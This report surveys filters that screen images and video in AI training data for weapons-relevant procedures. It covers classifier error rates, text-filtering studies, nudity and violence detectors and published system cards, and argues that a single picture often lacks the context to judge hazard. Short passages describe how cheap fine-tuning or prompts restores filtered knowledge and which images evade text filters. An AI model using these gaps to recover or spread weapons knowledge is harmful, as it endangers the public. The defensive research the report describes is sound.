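# Screening Images and Video for Weapons-Relevant Content in AI Training Data: How Good the Classifiers Are and What They Cost

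## What is a visual hazard filter, and why run one on training data?

A visual hazard filter is a program that scores images or video and removes those it rates as dangerous before an AI developer trains a model on them. Here, dangerous content means procedural hazards, which show how to carry out a process relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such content is difficult to filter partly because it may not look disturbing and can resemble a page from a chemistry textbook.

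Filtering the training data, and not just the finished model's answers, makes sense because a large model learns most of its information in pretraining. The developer gathers a corpus, the whole collection of text, images or video used for training, largely by copying the public web. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that later predictions are slightly better. Nobody chooses the individual facts the model learns, so if the web holds thousands of pages on descaling kettles, the model becomes competent at that, and the same goes for subjects the developer would prefer to keep out of the model.

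Developers can train the finished model to refuse dangerous questions, or screen what it writes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that these safeguards are fragile because the knowledge stays in the model and people keep finding prompts that bring it out. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a user can train the refusals away.

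Pretraining corpora now include images as well as text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure form for the same family of models, lists photographs, diagrams and illustrations as types of image. In one common method, described in *More Than Seeing* (2026), small patches of an image are turned into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent them) and placed in the same sequence as the text tokens. The model is then trained to predict only the text, using the image as context. The corpus in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) had 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion of captioned images and illustrated web documents. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026) added video and trained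 their models to generate visual content too.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here hazardous and harmless. Most classifiers give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold. The filter flags and removes every item that scores above the threshold.

Take descaling a kettle as a stand-in for a weapons procedure, and suppose a corpus of 10,000 images, 100 of which show how to do it. A filter might perform like this:

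| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows descaling | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Shows something else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of the corpus that is hazardous, is 1%. Recall, the share of hazardous items that the filter flags, is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are hazardous, is only 90 of 288, or 31%, and it falls further as the hazard gets rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. More than two-thirds of what this filter removes is harmless, a loss called collateral removal.

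Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower threshold, the filter catches some of the ten images it missed but also discards more harmless ones. The right setting depends on how much damage a missed item does and how much the discarded material was worth.

### What filtering has achieved on text

In the fullest public test of training-data filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing only the filtering. They wanted to keep the models from learning an area of biology that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for bioweapons knowledge. They measured how much the models knew about it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions.

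Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a large language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers in the proxy area. A document with fewer than two of those terms goes straight into the corpus, and 91.58% of roughly 410 million pretraining documents did. This stage costs almost nothing to run because it is string matching on ordinary processors. In the team's tests, the blocklist had 98% recall, but its precision was only 58% on documents from the benchmark's own collection and 44% once the test included general web pages.

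The second stage is meant to keep documents that the blocklist caught by mistake. ModernBERT-Large, a small text model that the team had trained further on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each document the blocklist caught, and the filter removes only those that score above a threshold. Engineers call a chain like this a cascade. Filters that need little compute process everything, and filters that need more process only what the earlier ones pass on.

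O'Brien and colleagues did not use both stages for every model. Their strong filter used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. Their weak filter used only the blocklist for the main 500 billion tokens and added the classifier for the last 50 billion, a final phase of training on higher-quality text called annealing. At the classifier threshold they chose, 0.0105, the filter removed about 5% of the annealing documents, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

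In the most compute-intensive version, which ran both stages on all the data, building and running the filter took 0.83% as many computing operations as training the model. About two-thirds of those operations went to larger language models that produced labels and practice documents, while running ModernBERT itself took about 0.25% of the training total. The filter used a larger share of chip time. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 H100-hours, which is about 19% of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. Chips that sat idle during the string matching may explain part of the difference between the two percentages.

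The filter worked as intended. On a version of the test that leaves out questions models can answer by guesswork, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the strong-filter model 35% and the weak-filter model 34%, where chance is 25%. In a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24% and 27%, about what random guessing would give. General knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the strong-filter model 43.2% and the weak-filter model 44.8%.

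The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on the kind of papers the test questions came from, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one, according to the *Deep Ignorance* blog post by EleutherAI, one of the labs involved. A comparison model, in which the team had suppressed the same knowledge after training, returned to its old score after only a little tampering.

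However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract containing the answer in front of the question, the filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A search tool could supply the same material. The team also concedes that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of that size would cost under $100 in chip time. That assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset, which may be the larger obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The models O'Brien and colleagues tested were also small by commercial standards and took only text.

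Other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be offensive without precise knowledge, whereas it learns scientific facts from a small subset of documents, which a filter can remove. If they are right, filtering is well suited to procedural hazards, which suggests that a visual filter should look for them.

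Anthropic published a smaller result in the same month, covering CBRN weapons generally. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of scoring a document, from matching names on a list to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's large models, whether the text broke a written policy. Claude did best, with an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 0.96, but it cost too much to run over a whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94, and Anthropic used that one instead.

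Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered the trained model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% relative reduction because it measures accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. That is a fair measure, but the absolute drop is 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss.

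Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write some, and Claude did best on this synthetic text. But when they added Claude as a second step after the small classifier and trained a model on the filtered data, the model's harmful score rose slightly. They guess that this happened because real web pages differ from the synthetic ones. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge, or whether the model could use that knowledge when a prompt supplied it.

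Later work supports the basic effect, but its results on durability are less encouraging. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, another stand-in, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. After they filtered whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual tokens instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters, with little loss on the subjects they kept.

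Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein sequence models, then restored the lost ability with about $80 of H100 time. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo by adding active suppression, which pushed the model away from medical text every 50 training steps. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.1 million tokens to undo the work, which is still a small number but about 20 times the 100,000 needed with filtering alone.

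That last figure is hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies used models of different sizes and different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, which is probably easier to reach than the ability to answer exam questions. Anyone who quotes a single number for how long the effect of filtering lasts should say which test it comes from.

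Leaks also matter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish by filtering a collection of children's stories in English and Spanish, but deliberately let a measured share of the Spanish through. The model quickly learned Spanish once even a few stories got past the filter. This was a toy experiment on a model with 64 million parameters, but it is a good reason to ask what a text filter fails to catch.

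### What gets past a text filter

Both the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline and Anthropic's take only text as input, which isn't a defect when the corpus contains only text. On a corpus that mixes text and images, they would still remove some images along with the surrounding text. For example, if an illustrated web page contains two blocklisted terms and the filter rejects the page, the page's images are removed too. But the filters would miss hazardous images whose accompanying text is missing, bland, or contained only in the image itself.

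The filters that developers describe publicly mostly target content other than weapons-relevant material. Google lists pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples of what it may filter from text and other media. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

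A scanned page is the simplest example of content that a text blocklist misses. A person can read it, but the file stores the words as pixels, so the blocklist has no text to match. The same is true of photographed notebooks, lecture slides and screenshots. A scanned plumbing manual from the 1950s could pass the blocklist with every word legible.

Diagrams contain fewer words. An exploded drawing of a kitchen tap shows where each washer goes with a handful of labels, or only numbers. The labels are part of the picture, and the caption may just say "Figure 3".

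Silent videos can also demonstrate a procedure. A clip of a titration, the drop-by-drop measurement that pupils practise in school chemistry, shows the glassware, the order of the steps and the colour change at which to stop. Without narration there is no transcript to scan, and the uploader may have given the clip an uninformative title such as "Tuesday lab".

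## What do existing image filters detect, and does any detect weapons-relevant procedures?

No developer appears to have published an image filter designed to detect weapons-relevant procedures. The filters used on image corpora are mostly designed to detect nudity, and a few to detect violence, gore or child abuse. Their makers wanted to catch images that are unpleasant or illegal to view.

### Nudity detectors

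NudeNet, a free and widely used object detector, draws boxes around body parts and labels each one as covered or exposed. Users decide which labels matter, so a dataset builder might discard pictures with exposed genitals and keep pictures of bare feet. This gives more control than a single score, but NudeNet has labels only for bodies and faces.

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large image datasets, built its detector on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions so that an image and a phrase describing it get similar embeddings. The version LAION used, ViT-L/14, turns each picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. LAION trained a small neural network to convert those numbers into a score from 0 (safe) to 1 ("not safe for work", or NSFW, the usual label for sexual and other explicit material).

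The chip company NVIDIA includes this detector in NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data. According to the tool's documentation page, *NSFW Filter*, the network takes up about 20 megabytes, and by default the filter removes images that score above 0.5. NVIDIA advises users to check a sample of scores and adjust the threshold for their own data. The network takes CLIP embeddings as input, so the user must first run CLIP over the whole corpus. That step uses most of the compute, but dataset builders often want the embeddings anyway for searching the collection, and scoring them takes little extra compute.

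This design could be used for subjects other than nudity. The 768 numbers describe the whole picture, and the network detects nudity because it was trained on examples labelled for it. With enough labelled pictures of people descaling kettles, a network of the same size could learn to score those instead, provided that CLIP's numbers preserve whatever distinguishes them from other pictures. For technical hazards, the labelled examples are missing.

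### Filters for violence and abuse

Patrick Schramowski, Christopher Tauchmann and Kristian Kersting built Q16 in 2022 to catch a broader range of "inappropriate" images. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data would offend, threaten or distress viewers. Q16 also relies on CLIP, comparing each picture's embedding with two reference embeddings, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. The team derived these references from photographs that people had rated as moral or immoral. Q16 would presumably pass a photograph of a titration, since people are unlikely to consider such an image immoral.

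Google and the non-profit Thorn both supply other organisations with classifiers for child sexual abuse imagery, mainly to find new images not yet on lists of known ones. These work broadly like other image classifiers and are trained on confirmed abuse images and harmless pictures. They are harder to study because possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers cannot easily build such a classifier or check its error rate. A weapons filter would face a milder version of this problem, because its training set would be a collection of weapons instructions.

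Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LAION's detector and Q16 on the same material in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. They wrote and collected 6,432 prompts asking for risky pictures in 14 categories, then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, to make two pictures for each prompt. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if at least one picture showed the risky content. They then repeated the test with each filter blocking whatever it flagged, so a lower success rate means a better filter.

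| Category of prompt | No filter | LAION's detector | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 17.2% | 83.4% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Weapons and conflicts | 84.6% | 81.6% | 36.5% |
| Drug crimes | 74.1% | 72.6% | 24.7% |

LAION's detector stops most pornography but almost no other unsafe content, while Q16 does roughly the opposite. A corpus that has been through "safety filtering" with LAION's detector alone has therefore been filtered mainly for pornography.

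Q16 more than halves the number of successful prompts for weapons, but the test measures whether a filter recognises a picture that looks like a battle or a drug deal, not whether it recognises instructions. Zhang and colleagues class "weapons and conflicts" as violence, alongside bloody content, and the category covers pictures in which weapons or fighting are visible. They took a similar approach to the prompts about crime, asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for objects that people associate with each crime and combining them into scenes.

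The results also omit how many harmless pictures each filter would discard, which matters a great deal when filtering a corpus. The pictures all came from an image generator, so they may be more stereotyped than photographs from the web.

Zhang and colleagues also found that risky prompts are easier to catch than risky pictures. A keyword list applied only to the prompts cut the weapons figure to 22.2%, lower than either image filter did. They attribute this to people expressing risky ideas in a fairly small set of words, whereas the same idea can look many different ways in a picture. This lends some support to filtering text first, although web captions, unlike prompts, don't have to state what the picture contains.

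### MONET, an example of current practice

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes its filtering in unusual detail. MONET is an open dataset of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. The team at Jasper Research selected the images from 2.9 billion image-text pairs in existing collections.

Most of the reduction came from filters unrelated to safety. For the two largest sources, the team dropped images that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or scored below 5 on an automatic measure of attractiveness. This left about 91 million of roughly 2.85 billion images, or 3%. The attractiveness filter may well remove many ugly scans and screenshots, but only incidentally, and it lets attractive diagrams through. The pool held 121.1 million images after the team added smaller collections and some AI-generated images and removed exact and near-exact copies within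 each source.

Aubin and colleagues began safety filtering by keeping a LAION image only if it also appeared in Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the dataset that LAION published in 2024. This removed 1.29 million images.

Next they ran three nudity detectors. Falcon is a vision transformer, a common type of image model, that its makers fine-tuned to give a yes-or-no answer. The detector from the dating-app company Bumble gives a score, and the team used the threshold Bumble recommends. Jasper's internal detector also gives a score, and the team tuned its threshold by hand. The pipeline discarded an image if any of the three flagged it, which removed another 1.19 million images. This rule raises recall, because each detector can catch what the others miss, but it lowers precision because their false alarms add up.

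Many of the images that Falcon rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. Aubin and colleagues also found many nude sculptures and paintings just above Bumble's threshold. They accepted these false alarms deliberately, which is reasonable when the pool is large and a model can learn about sculpture from other pictures. The same choice would be harder to justify for a filter that wrongly rejected chemistry diagrams, if those are scarcer and teach the model more.

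Finally, the team took a few known NSFW images as seeds, used DINOv2, a model that produces embeddings from images alone, to find the 100 closest images in the pool, and checked those by hand. None was harmful. This is a sensible spot check for leftover nudity, but it is small for a pool of 118.6 million and can reveal only images that resemble the seeds. To find dangerous diagrams this way, the team would have needed to use one as a seed.

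Together, the steps that changed the pool removed 2.48 million images, about 2% of it. By comparison, the team removed 3.36 million images for having watermarks and 2.42 million for coming from stock-photo sites. None of the steps that Aubin and colleagues describe screens for technical hazards. This matters little in a dataset for making attractive pictures, but people who build datasets for other kinds of models use much the same tools.

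One of the sample images they print is a textbook diagram of a plant, with labels for the stem, leaves and root hairs, and two magnified insets. It passed every filter, as it should have. The team then had several vision-language models (VLMs, which take images and text as input and answer in text) write new captions for the dataset. The original caption named only roots, stems and leaves, but the one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also included the smaller labels and described each inset. If the diagram had shown something dangerous, no step in the pipeline would have stopped it, and the new caption might have given a model trained on the data a second way to learn the content. But the new caption would also have given a text filter more to detect than the original did.

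### Filters that look for weapons

Several image filters have a "weapons" category. Guard models, which judge whether content breaks a written safety policy, often include one, and LlavaGuard is an example built for images. These categories mainly cover visible weapons, such as a rifle on a table, whereas a CBRN procedure may involve no recognisable weapon at any stage.

Security companies sell detectors that look only for guns. Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes software that searches surveillance footage for objects shaped like firearms. When the software's threat estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the images and can alert the school being monitored. Baltimore County, Maryland, connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras.

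In October 2025 the software raised an alert over a teenager eating Doritos outside a high school there. School safety officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal still contacted the school's police officer, and police handcuffed and searched four teenagers, according to the lawsuit the students filed in November 2026. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* covers the case, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education.

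The inspector general found that the monitoring service dismissed 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects required notifying the police. Some of the rest were replica guns or objects that deserved a second look, so not all of them were errors. But guns are so rare in front of school cameras that Omnilert needs people to sort through the alerts. A filter for billions of web images could send only a tiny fraction to human reviewers.

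Such detectors may also miss guns. Matthews reports that a student wounded in a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the handgun. No court has ruled on that claim.

A gun is also much easier to detect than a procedure, because it is one solid object with a familiar outline. A gun detector run over a web corpus would presumably flag film stills, hunting photographs and museum catalogues, nearly all of them irrelevant to CBRN weapons, and miss a page of laboratory drawings. General object detectors are also limited by the categories they recognize. Aubin and colleagues labeled the contents of MONET with a popular one, YOLO, which has 80 categories. Ten are kinds of food, and the only one they could count as design or graphics was "book".

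### What developers say about their own filters

The large AI companies could have better filters than the public ones, so it makes sense to check their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes filtering OpenAI's training data to reduce erotic text. A year later, an OpenAI system card listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content among the filtering targets.

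OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) comes closest to a public claim of multimodal CBRN filtering. GPT-4o learned from text, images, audio and video. According to the card, OpenAI used its Moderation API, which scores content for harm, and other "safety classifiers" to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards, including child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. The card does not specify whether the CBRN filter examined images or only text.

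The filter probably screened text rather than images, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A separate item on the same list covers image-generation datasets, and there OpenAI mentions filtering only for explicit content, such as graphic sexual material and child abuse imagery. The public Moderation API also accepted only text when the card came out, though OpenAI may have used something else internally. OpenAI did have the means to process training images at scale, because the card also describes fingerprinting pictures whose owners had opted out and removing every copy from the training data.

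OpenAI says in the card that most of the effective safety work happens after pretraining, because a data filter cannot deal with harms that depend on context. It describes filtering as an additional layer of defence.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters a year later on the training data for gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. That data was trillions of tokens of text, so the clearest account of the filters' use doesn't show whether they can screen images. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, adds that the company also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. A developer could similarly take fewer images from certain sources without examining any of them, but this would remove harmless images along with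 hazardous ones.

OpenAI reports that its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, extended to the composition of the pretraining data. Alignment here means how the model behaves, not what it knows about weapons.

Google says less about its method. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models, reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. Google's policies prohibit output such as instructions for harmful activities, but the report's safety section does not explain how the filter works or which kinds of data it covers. The equivalent passage in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions removing personal information and other sensitive data to protect privacy. Google tested whether the Gemma 4 models break its content policies when given an image, but this does not show what was in their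 training data. Anthropic's published filter takes only text.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) also provides some evidence about the filters on companies' finished products. It compared how well different models predict people's emotional reactions to pictures, and two of the commercial models refused some of the images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blocked only nudity and sexual scenes, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, including pictures of predators eating their prey. This fits the general pattern, but the picture sets were designed to provoke emotion, so they could not show whether either product would also block a technical drawing. A company's filter for users' uploads may also differ from the one for its training data.

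None of these documents describes a filter that examines pixels for CBRN content, though one may exist. The sentence in GPT-4o's card is compatible with such a filter, and a developer that had built one would have good reason to withhold the details, since describing what it catches would help people get around it. But without published details and error rates, other developers cannot copy the filter and outsiders cannot tell whether it works.

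### How mature each kind of filter is

The table compares the public evidence for each category. "None known" means that no public example is known, though companies may have private ones. The text row is included for contrast, because O'Brien and colleagues published both a method and measurements of its effect on the trained models.

| Category | Public tool or method | Public benchmark | Documented use on a corpus |
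|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content in images | NudeNet, LAION's detector, Falcon, Bumble | T2I-RiskyPrompt | Yes, including MONET |
| Violent or disturbing images | Q16 | T2I-RiskyPrompt | Google lists violence as something it may filter, without naming a tool |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Classifiers with restricted access | None open to the public, for legal reasons | Yes, in OpenAI's image-generation data, without error rates |
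| Guns and other visible weapons | Commercial gun detectors; Q16 in part | T2I-RiskyPrompt, for generated pictures | None known |
| CBRN-related text | Blocklist plus a small text classifier | WMDP-Bio | Yes, including the *Deep Ignorance* models and gpt-oss |
| CBRN procedures in images or video | None known | None known | None known; GPT-4o's card mentions CBRN filtering but not whether it covers images |

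## Can a single picture show that a procedure is hazardous?

Usually it can't, unless the picture contains writing or shows several steps. Nudity and gore are visible in a photograph, so a detector can find an exposed body from the pixels, whether the photograph came from a pornography site or a medical textbook. Content is a procedural hazard if someone could use it to carry out a weapons-relevant process, and a photograph may contain only a small part of what that person would need to know.

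People disagree, though, about which nudity to remove. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five written policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% under the loosest policy to 59% under the strictest. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), annotators record visible facts about an image, such as exposed genitals or a medical setting, and rules then turn those facts into a decision. A dataset builder can settle the rules in advance, as Aubin and colleagues did when they accepted the loss of some nude sculptures, and the image is then mostly enough to decide whether to remove it. A clearer policy doesn't help much with procedures, because the facts it refers to are often missing from the picture.

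### What the judgement depends on

Objects are the easiest thing to recognise in a picture. With enough labelled examples, a detector can learn to identify a centrifuge, which spins tubes to separate their contents by density. But most laboratory equipment is general-purpose, so identifying it reveals little about what the person is making.

The substance or organism matters more, and it often can't be identified by sight. Salt water looks like plain water in a test tube, and a harmless strain of a bacterium can look the same on a dish as a harmful one. If anything in the picture identifies the contents, it is probably a handwritten label.

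A single picture also may not show where a step falls in the sequence. Someone weighing out white powder may be starting a loaf of bread or finishing a batch of bath salts, and anyone who wanted to repeat the process would need to know what came before and after. *Understanding Multimodal Procedural Knowledge by Sequencing Multimodal Instructional Manuals* (2021) tested whether models could put the shuffled steps of instruction manuals back in order. CLIP was the most accurate model given only the pictures, at about 28%. Current models would probably do better, but some of the difficulty lies in the pictures, since dough looks much the same before and after the salt goes in.

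The surrounding text often includes information that the picture lacks, such as the name of the substance, the quantities and times, and the purpose of the procedure.

### One photograph, three labels

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants to remove instructions for making vaccines and keep everything else. The corpus contains three copies of an image of a woman in a white coat closing the lid of a centrifuge.

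In an online course on vaccine production, an image of tubes in a centrifuge illustrates a lesson on purification. The text says what is in the tubes and how long to spin them, so the filter should remove both the lesson and the image. The same image appears in a school worksheet on separating mixtures, where the tubes hold muddy water and the filter should keep the image. It is also a frame from a ten-second clip called "lab stuff", which has no sound or description. Only the uploader could say what is in those tubes, so the only accurate label is "unknown".

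A classifier given only the image must assign all three copies the same score. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the filter will be wrong about either the course or the worksheet. The developer could discard every such picture, but the filter would then remove pictures of centrifuges whether or not the procedure was hazardous.

### Why a better image model doesn't help

Suppose that hazardous and harmless items share one image distribution, so that p(x | hazardous) = p(x | harmless) for every image x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item is hazardous given its image is then the base rate, whatever the image shows.

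If hazardous and harmless procedures produce the same kinds of pictures, any rule based on the picture alone will flag the same share of each, so its recall r equals its false-positive rate f. If a fraction b of the pictures are hazardous, precision is br / (br + (1 − b)f), which then equals b. Suppose 10 of 1,000 centrifuge pictures show hazardous procedures and the rest come from vaccine courses. A filter that flags half of the pictures will on average catch 5 hazardous ones and discard 495 harmless ones, for a precision of 1%, the same as picking at random. A larger model or more training images would not help, because the picture doesn't contain the missing information. Only context can supply it, and only if the context differs between the hazardous and harmless items.

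In practice, the distributions of hazardous and harmless images overlap only partly. Suppose 20% of hazardous images look like no harmless image, and the other 80% are indistinguishable from harmless ones. The best possible image classifier can catch the first 20% with no false positives. To reach 90% recall, though, it must also flag 87.5% of the remaining hazardous images, and therefore 87.5% of the harmless ones. In general, recall minus the false-positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 1 and is 0.2 in this example.

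An image score can still narrow the search by separating laboratory pictures from unrelated ones, such as beach photographs. Suppose a corpus has a million images, and all 100 hazardous ones are among its 10,000 laboratory pictures. Selecting the laboratory pictures raises precision from 0.01% to 1%. If the hazardous pictures look the same as the other laboratory pictures, the images alone can't raise precision further, and the next stage of the cascade needs to use text.

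### Tests in which the context decides

Researchers who study AI assistants face another form of this problem, in which the text comes from a user's request instead of a web page. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) presented an early version. Its dataset includes hateful memes alongside harmless versions that change the picture or caption as little as possible. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is an insult over a picture of a skunk but a compliment over roses. A system that sees only the picture or only the words does badly on such pairs.

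*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) applied the idea to questions people might ask a chatbot. Each of its 269 cases (167 written by people and 102 with AI help) pairs a picture and a text that are acceptable separately but together call for a warning or a refusal. The safety filters on two commercial models let through about 95% of the inputs. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best of the 15 models tested on the human-written cases, giving a safe response about 53% of the time, and 13 models were below 50%.

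In the same year, *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MSSBench, which has 1,960 pairs of a request and an image. The image makes the request safe in half of the pairs and dangerous in the other half. For example, a question about how to practise running is fine if the image shows a clean walkway, but calls for a warning if it shows the edge of a cliff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models tested, averaged 69% on the chat questions but handled only 44% of the dangerous situations correctly.

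Newer models do much better. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, report scores on the chat questions of 88.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison with the 2024 results is rough because Zhou and colleagues graded ordinary answers, while the newer test counts verdicts of safe or unsafe.

Barrios and Barrios also found that a rule that labels an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels scores 82.3%. The rule works because the safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from a web search. On a corrected set of 88 image pairs, the rule falls to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92%. A test of a weapons filter could go wrong in the same way if its hazardous examples were old scans and its harmless ones were stock photographs.

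They averaged the scores of two small open models and used labelled cases to set a threshold that caught about 90% of unsafe situations. At that threshold, the pair also flagged between 35% and 80% of safe situations, depending on the benchmark. That false-positive rate would make the pair useless for screening a corpus, although larger models might do better.

Other tests keep the picture fixed and change only the words, which is closer to the centrifuge example. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request. They trained small classifiers on the internal activations of two VLMs and measured how often the classifiers scored a harmful case above a harmless one. The rate was 0.5 for the image-only classifiers, which is chance, as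 follows from the formal argument. It was 0.96 for a classifier given the request and a blank grey picture.

The wording alone had revealed the answer in the earlier test, so a harder test crosses safe and hazardous scenes with requests to look and requests to act. For example, spoiled food is safe to describe but not to serve. A rule that uses only the picture or only the words can pick out the unsafe combination in at most half of the groups. Classifiers that used both picked it out in 96% of groups with one VLM and 93% with the other.

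Classifiers that combined separately processed image and text still scored 93% and 86%. A corpus filter might therefore save some money by combining an image score with a text score instead of running a large model on both together. However, when the team moved trained classifiers from one benchmark to another, their scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, so a filter trained on one kind of context may fail on another.

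Large VLMs often fail to distinguish safe from unsafe instructions when the picture looks innocent. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,512 household scenes, each paired with a safe and an unsafe instruction. In one scene, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but moving it to the windowsill puts it next to the curtains. The 13 main models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged both instructions correctly in 24.1% of scenes on average, close to the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each instruction. However, the models mostly approved both instructions rather than guessing. Nearly all of the scenes were AI-generated, and newer models may do better.

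*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, is the benchmark nearest to technical material. People labeled 8,187 image-text pairs three times, once each for the image, the text and the combination. In one example, a chemistry textbook page is fine with a curious question but not with a malicious one. Models were about 90% accurate when the image and text were both plainly unsafe, but only 20% to 55% accurate when a safe image and safe text combined into something unsafe. In about a third of the errors on combinations, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly.

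None of these benchmarks covers weapons procedures or training data, and a reader's intentions are seldom as clear from a web page as a user's are from a chatbot request. The benchmarks support the narrower claim that the right label can depend on the words around a picture, and that models given both still miss this dependence fairly often.

A filter also needs a way to handle the "lab stuff" clip. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tested whether models can identify when a content policy can't be applied without knowing the audience or the purpose. Their cases cover dangerous behaviour as well as nudity and injury. The best model scored 64.5 out of 100 on a measure that weights both answers equally, against 88.9 for human experts. In cases that the picture and text together couldn't settle, GPT-5.4 was right 11% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 7% of the time. A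 filter built on such a model should have an explicit rule for unclear items, because the model will tend to decide anyway.

### Pictures that carry their own context

Some single images contain a whole procedure. A clinic's handwashing poster has numbered drawings, with arrows for the movements and a line of text under each drawing. It also specifies the soap and how long to scrub, so it includes everything that was missing from the centrifuge photograph.

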